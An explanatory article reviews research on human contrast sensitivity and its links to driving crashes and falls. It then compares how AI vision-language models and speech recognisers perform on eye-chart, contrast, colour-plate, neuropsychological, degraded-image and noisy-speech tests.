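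Lighting explains another part of the disagreement. The 2020 study tested the same drivers in bright light and in light about 28 times dimmer, and counted the same kinds of crash for both, so differences between samples can't explain the result. Only the dim-light score predicted crashes, and its ratio rose to 1.50 when Owsley and colleagues counted only at-fault crashes. Better crash records did not make the bright-light score predictive, as its ratio for at-fault crashes was 0.77.

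Most of the crashes (77%) happened in daytime, and there were too few at night to analyse separately, so the study can't show whether people who see poorly in the dark crash more in the dark. The researchers adjusted only for age and miles driven, so poor dim-light vision may partly be a sign of something else, such as general decline. One driver had 13 crashes and three had seven. Clusters like these make the intervals from a standard crash-count model too narrow unless analysts correct for them, and the interval for all crashes only just excludes 1.

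The Salisbury data offer mixed support for testing in harder conditions. Acuity in dim light predicted crashes no better than ordinary acuity, but sensitivity to glare did. Rubin and colleagues had people read the Pelli-Robson chart with and without a bright light shining at them, and counted how many letters they lost to the glare. Beyond a loss of three letters, the crash risk roughly doubled with each further six letters lost. Below three, however, greater sensitivity to glare went with a lower risk, and self-reported changes in driving habits didn't explain this.

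The 2021 study shows that contrast tests pick out drivers whom the letter chart would pass, since 17 of its 154 drivers had impaired contrast sensitivity and only three had poor acuity. But it can't show which test predicts crashes better, because three people are too few to estimate the risk from poor acuity. The contrast result is also fragile. If everyone drove similar distances, a rate ratio of 2.7 implies that those 17 drivers had about 20 of the 81 recorded events, and 55 of the 81 were near-crashes. *New research assesses naturalistic driving techniques to link vision impairment*, from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, defines near-crashes as last-second manoeuvres to avoid a collision and argues that they have the same underlying causes as crashes. It also quotes Cynthia Owsley, who argues for using video instead of police reports because the people who write the reports didn't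 see the crash and may have prejudices about older drivers.

Pooling the studies doesn't settle which measure is better. García-Lozada, Rivera-Pinzón and Ibáñez-Pinilla (2025), in *Relationship Between Visual Acuity, Colour Vision, Contrast Sensitivity and Stereopsis*, combined results from 2,172 people and found a risk ratio of 1.42 for poor contrast sensitivity (1.01–2.00) and 1.04 for poor acuity (0.74–1.46). In a second pool, of about 3,300 people, the ratios were 1.01 for contrast sensitivity and 1.08 for acuity. Their analysis left out studies that recorded people's driving, so it doesn't include the dim-light result.

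The useful field of view test, which measures attention and speed as well as sight, may predict everyday difficulty better than either eye chart. It flashes up a car or truck in the centre of a screen and another towards the edge, and the person has to identify the first while locating the second. In Salisbury, drivers who did badly on the test had about twice the crash risk of those with no loss (a ratio of 2.12, with an interval of 1.32–3.39).

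### Falls

*Dynamic trajectories in visual function and fall risk in older adults* (Huang, Qureshi and Hamedani, 2026) used the national survey behind the 1.60 threshold to compare how 6,327 people's vision changed between 2022 and 2023 with whether they fell in 2024. People whose distance acuity worsened by more than 0.1 logMAR had 1.44 times the odds of a fall in the past year. A decline of the same size in contrast sensitivity was not associated with higher odds (0.98). Only a decline of more than 0.3 was associated with clearly higher odds (1.95).

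Measurement noise may explain why small declines in contrast sensitivity didn't matter. If a single test has a random error of 0.11, two tests of a person whose eyes haven't changed will differ by more than 0.1 about half the time. In the survey, the scores of 59% of people changed by that much, and more people seemed to improve than to worsen. Chance alone would produce changes of more than 0.3 in only about one person in 20.

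Even the positive results need some caution. With three measures of vision, three sizes of change, two directions and five outcomes, the researchers could make 90 comparisons. They report seven significant results, but we would expect four or five by chance alone. One of the seven is the opposite of what we would expect, with more falls among people whose near vision had improved.

### Why clinics rarely test it

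Contrast tests might still be useful as an early warning. When researchers at the Smith-Kettlewell institute followed up the older people they had tested, poor low-contrast vision predicted later loss of acuity. This result can help identify a group at higher risk, but it doesn't show that an individual patient has a disease. The Michigan examination of 1,159 people found contrast testing unreliable for detecting disease in individuals.

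Lack of time is the weakest reason for leaving out a contrast sensitivity test, at least for the Pelli-Robson chart. Owsley and colleagues describe it as brief, easy to administer and reproducible enough for large studies. But the versions with better evidence for predicting crashes use dim light or glare, so they need extra equipment, and the dim-light versions also need time for the patient's eyes to adapt.

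Repeatability is a bigger problem when a doctor follows one person from year to year, because small changes may be noise. Huang and colleagues also note that nobody has properly defined how large a change in logCS matters to patients, whereas a line on the letter chart is a familiar unit for acuity.

A doctor can't choose a treatment from a low contrast sensitivity score alone, because many eye diseases can cause one. Cataract is the most hopeful case. In the follow-up that Owsley presents, drivers who had cataract surgery crashed 5.77 times per million miles and those who didn't crashed 8.96 times, a difference of about 50% after statistical adjustment. But surgery improved their acuity as well as their contrast sensitivity, and an eye doctor can see a cataract without testing either. To justify the extra test, researchers would need to show that patients do better when their doctors know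 the contrast score.

Xu and colleagues report that most licensing authorities still ask for an acuity of about 20/40, and conclude that no visual test reliably predicts driving safety by itself. Adding an ordinary contrast chart would probably prevent few crashes. In the 2020 study, the quarter of drivers with the worst bright-light scores had, if anything, fewer crashes per mile than everyone else.

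## How do AI vision models do on eye-clinic tests?

OpenAI's GPT-4o did very well on human eye charts in preliminary trials by Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024). They tried Snellen charts, contrast sensitivity charts and tumbling-E charts, where the patient says which way a rotated E points. Their paper, *Vision language models are blind*, gives no scores for these trials. They had considered using human eye exams to test vision-language models, but designed harder tests instead.

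We shouldn't read much into that success. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues avoided existing eye tests partly because models may have learned them from the internet. Ordinary image files also can't reproduce the faint end of a contrast chart. They store 256 levels of brightness, and neighbouring light greys differ by about 1% in luminance. The faintest letters on the Pelli-Robson chart have a contrast of 0.56%, so in a digital copy they either vanish or come out too dark.

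### Which way does the E point?

Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) uploaded six tumbling-E charts to four consumer chatbots, each with a fast mode and a slower "thinking" mode, and published the scores in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*. Every chart had 61 Es in eleven rows of decreasing size. The Es all pointed the same way on four charts and in mixed directions on the other two.

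| Chatbot | All charts, fast mode | All charts, thinking mode | Chart with every E pointing up, fast mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% | 0% |
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% | 64.3% |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% | 0% |

The chatbots usually gave all 61 Es on a same-direction chart the same answer, right or wrong. Acuity problems would show up in the small letters first, so these are not acuity problems. In fast mode, Claude scored 98.7% on the mixed-direction charts, which would be hard to do without recognising an upward E. Yet when every E pointed up, it called them all "down".

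The same habit makes the correct answers less impressive, because a chatbot could get full marks on a same-direction chart by reading the largest E and repeating that answer 60 times, without making out the bottom row. Only the mixed charts test whether it can read the small letters.

Accuracy depended as much on the wording of the request and how the model was accessed as on the picture. Through Anthropic's programming interface, Claude scored 98.6% when the request included a rule for working out which way an E faced and 50.1% when it didn't. In the chat app, the same rule lowered Claude's accuracy by 8 or 9 points. Wasif and colleagues didn't record the exact model version in every session, so some of these differences may come from different versions.

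Models have something like an acuity limit. Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, found that vision-language models consistently struggle with blurred or low-resolution text, and that a model they had trained on such text beat much larger ones on text 20 pixels or smaller. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) offers the best comparison between people and models of late 2026. It tested 14 models on naming objects in increasingly blurred photographs. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 tolerated about as much blur as four human observers before accuracy fell halfway to chance, and no model tolerated more than the people. However, the people saw each photograph for only a fifth of a second, so they might have done better with more time.

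### Measuring a contrast sensitivity function

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues went beyond charts and measured whole contrast sensitivity curves. Their main comparison covers eight open models that are small by commercial standards, with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The researchers started with random noise, like the static on an old television, and filtered it to leave texture of only one fineness. Each image was 256 pixels wide and represented 4 degrees of visual angle. For each fineness, they made images at 160 contrasts, evenly spaced from 0 to 0.8. They asked each model whether the image contained a pattern, using 25 different wordings and ten noise images for every combination of wording, fineness and contrast. This gave 40,000 yes/no answers per model at each fineness.

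The next step was to plot the share of "yes" answers against contrast and fit a Weibull curve, a common form of psychometric function:

P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β)

P(c) is the probability of a "yes" at contrast c. The constant α sets where on the contrast scale the curve rises, and β sets how steeply. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues defined the threshold as the contrast at which P reaches 50%, which is c = α × (ln 2)^(1/β).

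If α is 0.1 and β is 2, the threshold is 0.1 × √0.693, or 0.083, and the contrast sensitivity is 1/0.083, or 12. For comparison, Thompson and colleagues put the peak contrast sensitivity of normal human vision at 199.

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues averaged each model's results over the 25 wordings to get one curve per model, then compared it with a standard human curve. The correlation measures how similar the two curves' shapes are, regardless of their height. The root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical gap between them in units of contrast sensitivity.

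| Model | Parameters | Correlation with human curve | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 billion | 0.86 | 131.6 |
| InternVL2.5 | 8 billion | 0.84 | 131.6 |
| Magma | 8 billion | 0.76 | 131.2 |
| InternVL2.5 | 4 billion | 0.69 | 125.2 |
| InternVL3 | 2 billion | 0.59 | 125.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7 billion | 0.54 | 109.8 |
| InternVL3 | 8 billion | 0.37 | 126.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 0.31 | 130.6 |

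No model's contrast sensitivity curve matched the human curve in both shape and height. The three models with the most human-like shapes have almost identical errors, from 131.2 to 131.6. This would happen if their sensitivity were tiny compared with a person's, because the error would then be roughly the height of the human curve. If so, a curve with a correlation of 0.86 has about the right shape but only a small fraction of the right height, which in a patient would be a severe loss of contrast sensitivity.

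The left-right position of these curves means less than it does for a patient, because a model has no viewing distance. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues had to assume one, equivalent to 64 pixels per degree. A different assumption would shift every model's curve sideways and could change its correlation with the human curve.

### Sensitive, or quick to say yes?

The height of the curves can also depend on how readily a model answers "yes". A model that does so more readily will reach 50% "yes" answers at a lower contrast than one that does so less readily, even if neither is better at telling a pattern from a blank image. Patients reading the Pelli-Robson chart have to name the letters, so they get no credit for just claiming to see something.

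Signal detection theory separates the two. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) applies it to models that have to say whether two photographs show the same animal. The formulas use the hit rate H (how often the model says "yes" when that is right) and the false alarm rate F (how often it says "yes" when that is wrong):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The result d′ measures how well the model tells the two cases apart. The criterion c (unrelated to the contrast c above) measures bias and is negative for a model that leans towards "yes".

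In a hypothetical test, two models judge whether images contain a pattern at 3% contrast. Model A says "yes" to 50% of images with the pattern and 2% of blank ones, while Model B says "yes" to 84% and 16%. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they distinguish patterned images from blank ones equally well. But if the threshold is defined as the contrast at which a model says "yes" to 50% of patterned images, A's threshold is 3% and B's is lower, so B appears more sensitive.

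The Weibull fit can't correct for this because P(0) is zero for any values of α and β, which is equivalent to fixing the guess rate at zero in the standard psychometric function. The 160 contrasts included 0, so the experiment also recorded how often each model answered "yes" to a blank image, and those answers could have been used to calculate d′.

Vision-language models can be very biased towards one answer. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), 19 of them judged whether portraits were real, and some had stronger biases than any seen in people. The task was different and the models were newer, so we can't infer from this how biased the eight open models were.

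The wording of the question also changed the answers a lot in some models, especially the InternVL2.5 pair, and much less in LLaVA-1.5. Some of this variation may be reasonable, because the 25 questions included "Is there a noise on the image?" and "Is there a design on the image?", and an honest observer looking at filtered noise could answer yes to one and no to the other. Averaging over wordings therefore mixes different questions as well as different phrasings of the same one.

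The contrasts are evenly spaced from 0 to 0.8, about 0.005 apart, so the two lowest above zero correspond to sensitivities of 199 and 99. This spacing would be too coarse for a model with human-level sensitivity, because almost the whole rise of a good human observer's curve would fall between neighbouring points. It is adequate for a model with a threshold of 0.083.

A better design would show the model two images, one blank and one with a faint pattern, and ask which has the pattern. A tendency to answer "yes" would then not affect the score, though the tester would still have to vary the order in case the model tends to pick the first image.

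Testing models on text also avoids the yes/no problem. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) gave four older open models passages in black or progressively paler grey text and asked questions about them. When the text was faint, the models made more errors and relied more on any words left in black, even if those words were irrelevant. By our conversion, even the palest grey had a contrast of about 13% on a standard screen, many times what a person with normal sight needs to read large letters. But three of the four models answered very few questions correctly in any condition, so the result is mostly about one model, Qwen2-VL-7B.

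### When detecting a pattern well is a weakness

High contrast sensitivity gives a patient a margin of safety in fog. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found what looks like the reverse in the 2- and 8-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3.

The researchers asked the models to sort photographs into ten categories after removing detail at one level of fineness at a time. In a second experiment, they left the detail in and added noise at one level of fineness, adjusting its strength so that every version differed from the original by the same overall amount, measured pixel by pixel. In both experiments, accuracy fell most when the change was at the level of fineness the model detected best, and the more sensitive of the two models lost more accuracy. Adding noise reduced accuracy more than removing detail did.

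So high sensitivity to a band of detail showed that the model relied on that band. This makes sense, since neither adding noise to a band nor removing its detail affects a model that doesn't use it. People might well show the same pattern if their vision were disturbed one band at a time.

This result means that a tester can't treat a high contrast sensitivity score as a general sign of robustness. It doesn't show that the more sensitive model would do worse in fog, because fog reduces contrast in every band, while these experiments disturbed one band and left the others clear. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also chose the two models because their curves had a human-like peak, and with only two, the greater loss in the more sensitive model could easily be a coincidence.

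### Inside the image encoder

A yes/no answer depends on the language part of the model as well as the visual part. In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human...*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) avoided language by testing 45 image encoders, the components that turn a picture into a list of numbers (a feature vector).

They gave an encoder a plain grey image and the same image with a faint pattern, and measured the angle between the two feature vectors:

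S = (1/π) × arccos(cosine similarity of the two vectors)

If S is 0, the encoder treats the images as equivalent, and larger values mean a bigger difference. Because the steps between brightness levels in ordinary image files are often larger than the smallest differences people can detect, Cai and colleagues modified the encoders to accept unrounded values.

This method gives no threshold because it has no right or wrong answers, so nothing corresponds to 50% detection. Cai and colleagues instead checked whether patterns that people find equally hard to see produce equal values of S, and whether S rises as the pattern gets stronger. No encoder followed the human curve for detecting faint patterns. Meta's DINOv2 did have a peak at medium fineness, as people do, but the responses of OpenCLIP and SAM 2 were erratic.

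The encoders did particularly badly on dark images. Human contrast sensitivity also falls in dim light, but it fell faster in all the encoders, and fastest in OpenCLIP. Cai and colleagues suggest that the training photographs may be the cause, since most were presumably well exposed and had little information in their dark areas. Of these results, this one is the most relevant to the night-driving problem, though a real camera would add noise in the dark and these images had none.

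The encoders matched human vision more closely when the background was busy. People find it harder to see a pattern on top of another of similar fineness, and DINOv2 and OpenCLIP reproduced this effect well. This may be because natural photographs contain many overlapping textures but few barely visible stripes on plain grey.

Later results for encoders are also mixed. *JLD* (2026) found human-like effects of texture and orientation in one encoder, but that encoder's contrast sensitivity peaked at coarser patterns than a person's. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) compared the range of colours an encoder treats as the same with the range people can't tell apart. The best encoder's overlap score was about 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match.

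For benchmark users, the most relevant finding from Cai and colleagues is that an encoder's similarity to human vision seemed unrelated to its size or to its performance on higher-level tasks. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports something similar for the way people group shapes: tests on 15 encoders and 30 larger models showed differences from human perception that had not appeared in conventional accuracy scores. But these differences aren't necessarily defects, since an encoder that was more sensitive than a person to fine stripes would get a lower similarity score from Cai and colleagues' method.

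### Numbers hidden in dots

Plates like those in colour-blindness tests provide stronger evidence that models with equal scores on clean images can differ when the signal is weak. In *HueManity*, Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 1,000 plates in which a two-digit number is visible only because its dots differ in colour from the dots around it. They also tested the models on the same numbers in plain white on black.

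Six models read every plain number correctly. On the dot plates, GPT-4.1 scored 33.6%, GPT-4.1 mini scored 19%, and the other four scored 1% or less. Random guessing would get 1.1%. When the plates showed letters as well as digits, the best score was 3%.

The numbers on the plates were legible. Sixteen volunteers averaged 99.4%, and ResNet-50, an older type of image classifier, reached 96.5% after training on 2,000 plates. Showing the models a few solved examples did not work as well as training. With five examples, GPT-4.1 mini's score fell to 6%.

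Each dot is easy to see, so faintness is probably not the main difficulty. The observer has to notice which dots belong together while their brightness and exact shade vary at random. All nine models are now old. Chen had three newer ones, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, arrange the 15 coloured caps of a standard clinical test, and all three ordered them as people with normal colour vision do. This shows that they can tell colours apart, but not whether they could pick out a number made of dots.

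### Clear pictures, wrong answers

GPT-4o did well on eye charts, but not as well on the tests that Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues designed to replace them. The researchers asked models whether two circles overlap, how often two lines cross and how many squares are nested inside each other. GPT-4o averaged 50% over the seven tasks, compared with 24% for guessing. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 78%. Larger images made little difference on the line and circle tasks, which suggests that resolution wasn't the problem.

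Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025), in *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, made the comparison with patients more systematic. In late 2024, they gave 51 tests from six collections, including ones that doctors use after a stroke, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The tests ranged from comparing the lengths of lines to naming objects from their silhouettes. As in a clinic, they counted a score more than two standard deviations below the average of healthy adults as a deficit.

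GPT-4o and Claude each had deficits on 18 of the 50 tests with usable norms, and Gemini had deficits on 16. If scores follow a bell curve, a healthy person would score low enough to count as having a deficit on about one test in 50. The models were slightly better than people at recognising objects. They could also name letters and shapes printed separately, but did much worse when the same letters and shapes overlapped.

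*Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study*, the University of Auckland's announcement of the paper in Nature Machine Intelligence, compares this profile with visual form agnosia, a difficulty in interpreting shapes that can follow brain damage. Patients with that condition usually have trouble recognising objects too, so the models' profile is extremely rare in people. Katherine Storrs attributes it to training data that contain plenty of named objects but few captions giving a line's exact position or length.

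Some of the individual deficits are uncertain. One of the collections has only five questions per test, so a single mistake lowers the score by 20 percentage points. On tests where healthy adults are nearly perfect, their scores vary so little that a few errors by a model can count as a clinical deficit. The type of question may also have affected the results, since most of the naming tasks were in the object recognition group, where the models did best. But the three models had very similar strengths and weaknesses across the 51 tests, which would be unlikely if the deficits were mainly noise.

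None of these results are evidence of poor contrast sensitivity. Tangtartharakul and Storrs list acuity and visual-field sensitivity among the things still to test. Their models failed on clear drawings, so a patient with the same scores would need to see a neurologist more than take a contrast test. Benchmark users therefore face a problem broader than weak signals, because a model that names objects as well as a person can still fail at seemingly simpler tasks on undegraded images.

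Newer models still have this weakness. In *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 failed tasks that involve comparing distant parts of an image or following a line across it. Even models that did well on earlier tests with simple shapes failed these tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 problems, such as counting tangled loops or separate regions, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3. Three people averaged 96%. Five problems of each kind are too few to rank the models reliably, but the lowest human score was 94% and the highest model score was 11%.

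## How much accuracy do AI systems lose on degraded images and sound?

AI systems usually lose little accuracy on mildly degraded pictures, but heavy noise can lower even a leading model's score by about ten percentage points. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on questions that combined sound with pictures or video. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 84.2% correctly from clean inputs and 73.6% when heavy noise covered the images. Its accuracy fell by only half a point under heavy defocus blur.

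Researchers have measured losses like these systematically since 2019, when Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C. It tests how well image classifiers label photographs to which noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage such as compression has been added in graded steps. The gap between people and networks on degraded photographs has since narrowed. In Chen's blur tests, the best models did about as well as people who saw each picture only briefly.

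### 133 ways to damage a picture

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied the same approach to vision-language models. It tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The models have 4 to 30 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. The images were changed in 49 ways. Forty-two of the changes had mild, medium and severe versions, and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, had only one, for a total of 133 settings.

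The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. The MMBench questions depend heavily on what is visible in the picture, while MMMU-Pro has professional-level questions in subjects from science to the humanities. The main results cover nine models that had to answer without reasoning first.

A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how much the pictures helped in the first place, so Saxena and colleagues also removed the images altogether and calculated two further figures:

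visual gain = accuracy with clean images − accuracy with no images

relative corruption error = (drop / visual gain) × 100%

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% on MMBench with clean images and 42.0% with no images, a visual gain of 48.2 points. The most harmful corruption setting lowered its accuracy by 30.2 points, to 60.0%. The model still answered most questions correctly, but it had lost about 63% of its visual gain (30.2/48.2). This share is its relative corruption error, and at 100% the model would do no better than with no images.

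Most mild changes barely lowered accuracy. On MMBench, they lowered it by a point (about nine questions) or less in 80% of cases. Severe changes lowered it by a point or less in 25% of cases and by more than ten points in 10%.

Enlarging the image sixfold, with software filling in the new pixels, caused the largest drop for every model, between 26 and 34 points. Warping it as if it were printed on rubber caused a drop of 23 to 29 points. Saxena and colleagues suggest that these changes disrupt the small patches into which most image encoders divide a picture. Enlarging a picture doesn't make anything in it fainter, so the largest drop has little in common with failing to see a pale letter.

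Some of the drops may come from correct answers being marked wrong. Turning the image upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points on average, inverting its colours by 10.1, and mirroring it by 6.9. If a question asks what is on the left or what colour a car is, these changes can alter the right answer while the answer key stays the same.

The model families differed most on ordinary damage. The table gives the average drop on MMBench, in points, for four severe changes.

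| Severe change | Qwen3-VL | Molmo2 | InternVL3.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain, as in photographs taken in poor light | 5.1 | 5.6 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| Pixelation | 6.1 | 8.3 | 13.0 | 11.4 |
| Shrinking | 4.9 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| Enlarging | 28.7 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 32.1 |

Neither size nor clean accuracy explains these differences. InternVL3.5-8B and Molmo2-8B are about the same size and scored 89.1% and 88.4% on clean images. Severe grain lowered InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy by 13.7 points, and that of the two Molmo2 models by an average of 5.6 points.

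### Looking bad and being hard

How bad an image looks is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose. Mild glass blur, which scrambles neighbouring pixels as frosted glass would, cost 8.1 points on average on MMBench. Severe darkening, to a tenth of the original brightness, cost 1.6. (The paper also gives an average of 4.0 for darkening in the Qwen family, which is hard to reconcile with 1.6 across all nine models, but even 4.0 is well below that family's 7.0 for mild glass blur.)

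The comparison is less paradoxical than it sounds, because the researchers chose the "mild" and "severe" settings separately for each kind of damage and didn't measure how well people do on the same images. Mild glass blur even did more harm than severe glass blur. In the InternVL family, it lowered accuracy by 9.8 points, compared with 7.1 for the severe version, so the mild setting may not have been mild.

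Darkening is also a weaker test than it looks, because dividing the luminance of both a letter and its background by ten leaves their Weber contrast unchanged. A darkened image has fewer distinct shades and would be harder for a person to see on a screen, but a model receives the pixel values directly, without relying on pupils or night vision.

### When the questions don't need the picture

Degraded images lowered accuracy much less on MMMU-Pro, where the largest drop for any of the nine models was 14.5 points. But the images also contributed less to accuracy on that benchmark, with an average visual gain of 11.9 points, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. If a model gets most of its correct answers from the text, degrading the images can't lower its accuracy much.

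Qwen3-VL-4B is a clear example. Its worst drop was 26.3 points on MMBench and only 7.4 on MMMU-Pro. However, its visual gain on MMMU-Pro was just 7.1 points, so its relative corruption error there was 104%, against 55% on MMBench. The smaller drop was the more complete visual failure. Averaged over all 133 settings, damaging the images even raised this model's MMMU-Pro score slightly. (With 532 questions, a gain as small as 7.1 points is itself uncertain, so the 104% is a rough figure.)

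Reasoning before answering didn't protect the models either. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0% on MMMU-Pro with clean images, against 35.2% for the version that answered directly. When the images were enlarged sixfold, the two scored 26.9% and 26.3%, so the advantage of reasoning shrank from almost 15 points to 0.6.

### Faded pictures

Lowered contrast is the closest match to the clinical test. Saxena and colleagues included it, and their severe version reduced contrast to a tenth of the original setting. They don't report a separate drop for it, but they list the five most harmful severe changes for each model, and lowered contrast is never among them on MMBench. It must therefore have reduced Qwen3-VL-30B's score by less than 6 points and no model's by more than 13.

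*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) had eight models describe charts from scientific papers. An AI judge marked the descriptions against an expert's, with 100 meaning no errors. On 100 charts with lowered contrast, two stronger models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 87.0 and 85.1. Both lost roughly 3 to 5 points, depending on whether the comparison is with the original charts with or without their captions. Tilting the charts by 15 degrees lowered scores far more, by an average of 19.4 points across the eight models.

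However, the faded charts had far more contrast than the minimum people can see, which is 1 or 2% for large letters. Their settings suggest that the software multiplied each pixel value by 0.3 and added 50, which turns black into dark grey and white into mid-grey. By our conversion, black text would still have a contrast of about 85% on a standard screen. The contrast of a pale grey gridline would fall from about 21% to 12%.

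The test covered only the easy end of the contrast range, like the first few letters of a Pelli-Robson chart, so it is surprising that the models lost any accuracy. Part of the loss may not be visual, though. The judge's checklist included colours, so a model that correctly described a faded blue bar as grey could lose marks.

Oamen and colleagues blurred single labels until nobody could recover them, then asked the models to read them. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it couldn't read the label in 71% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 8%, though their scores on clean charts differed by only 1.4 points. GPT-5.2 gave a definite answer 96% of the time (a response could do both). In one chart it replaced "Academic Funding" with "Customer Support", a category that appeared nowhere in the figure. Patients also guess at faint letters on an eye chart, but their examiner knows the right answers, while someone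 using GPT-5.2 to read a badly scanned chart doesn't.

### More noise, fewer pixels

The accuracy lost to noise depends heavily on how much noise a tester adds. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) covers GLM-5.3, a large language model that the researchers connected to an image encoder. On MMMU-Pro, noise with a strength of up to 0.10 made no measurable difference, so a tester who stopped there would have found no weakness (a strength of 1 is presumably the whole range from black to white). In a smaller sample, accuracy fell by 5.6 points at 0.25, 9.4 at 0.5 and 19.4 at 1.0. A larger test at 1.0 found a loss of 21.4 points. These results look like the upper part of a psychometric function, which is flat at first and then falls.

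Kang and colleagues' results suggest that newer commercial models withstand heavy noise no better than open ones. It lowered the scores of the six commercial models, all versions of Gemini, by an average of 11.6 points, and those of the eight open models by 11.3. The drops varied widely within each group. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 78.4% to 62.8%, while Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus fell only from 73.6% to 70.4%. With 273 questions, each score has a sampling error of two to three points, so models with similar drops can't be ranked reliably.

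Annotators checked the damaged pictures and sound in these tests and threw out any they could no longer interpret. The remaining noisy images therefore still made sense to people, though that doesn't mean people could answer the questions correctly. This filtering can also make models look better. Annotators rejected few of the noisy images, but at the heaviest setting they rejected 83% of the images with parts covered up. The remaining covered images were probably easier, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's small loss of 1.3 points on them is best read as a minimum.

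Gemini 3.1 Pro lost no accuracy in this test when image resolution was greatly reduced, but other questions depend much more on fine detail. In *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,200 questions, with each image at 12 sizes. To avoid the problem with MMMU-Pro, they discarded questions that two strong models could both answer without the image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at five of the sizes.

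| Longer side of image | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,344 pixels | 56.7 | 59.5 | 59.9 |
| 672 pixels | 53.4 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| 448 pixels | 51.0 | 57.1 | 53.2 |
| 224 pixels | 47.4 | 48.2 | 44.5 |
| 112 pixels | 42.3 | 42.0 | 36.2 |

All three models are now old, but the differences between tasks probably still apply. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results for each kind of question. In those fits, shrinking an image from 1,344 to 112 pixels lowers scores by about 2 points on questions about the overall scene and about 46 points on questions that require reading text, so an average over both would not accurately describe either.

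Most models also have less material to process when an image is smaller, which could lower accuracy even if no useful detail were lost. Li and colleagues tested this by adding blank borders to 224-pixel images, which raised accuracy by at most 0.8 points. Using software to sharpen the images and double their size raised it by 2.8 points, about a third of the accuracy gap between 224-pixel images and real 448-pixel ones. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from missing detail.

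### Speech in noise

Some speech recognisers now cope with background noise better than people do. The usual measure of noisiness is the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB):

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at 0 dB they are equal. At −2.5 dB the noise has about 1.8 times the power of the speech.

In *Too Good to Be True* (2026), de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann asked 20 people to transcribe recordings with ratios between −2.5 and 10 dB, and ran seven speech recognisers on the same recordings. They scored word accuracy, which is 100% minus the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. The results for people and five of the recognisers were:

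| Listener | Clean speech | Noisy speech | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% | 9.5 |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 2.0 |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 4.0 |
| Whisper Base (English) | 97.0% | 85.9% | 11.1 |
| wav2vec2 | 96.1% | 70.2% | 25.9 |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% | 36.4 |

Parakeet and Whisper Base tied on clean speech but were 9 points apart in noise. Wav2vec2 was less than a point behind them on clean speech and 25 points behind Parakeet in noise. A buyer who chose between these three by their scores on clean speech could easily pick the wrong one for a busy call centre.

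The human scores probably include some typing and memory errors, since people missed nearly 5% of words even in clean speech. Comparing the drops is therefore fairer than comparing the scores, and Parakeet's drop was about a fifth of the human one. De Oliveira and colleagues scored any transcript with more errors than words as 0% instead of giving it a negative score, which slightly favored Whisper because it sometimes repeats a phrase over and over. They also pooled all the noise levels for the human comparison, so it doesn't show the signal-to-noise ratio at which people or machines start to fail.

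All seven recognisers have fewer than a billion parameters, but they already beat the listeners, so the conclusion would change only if larger models did worse. For pictures, results from small models might exaggerate the weakness of the best systems.

*Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. People got 80% of key words right at 0 dB, while a speech recogniser had an error rate above 80% in heavy noise. But the human results came from nine volunteers and earlier studies, and some of the tests used overlapping voices, where part of the difficulty is knowing which voice to follow. De Oliveira and colleagues' comparison is stronger because it used more listeners and gave them the same recordings as several recognisers.

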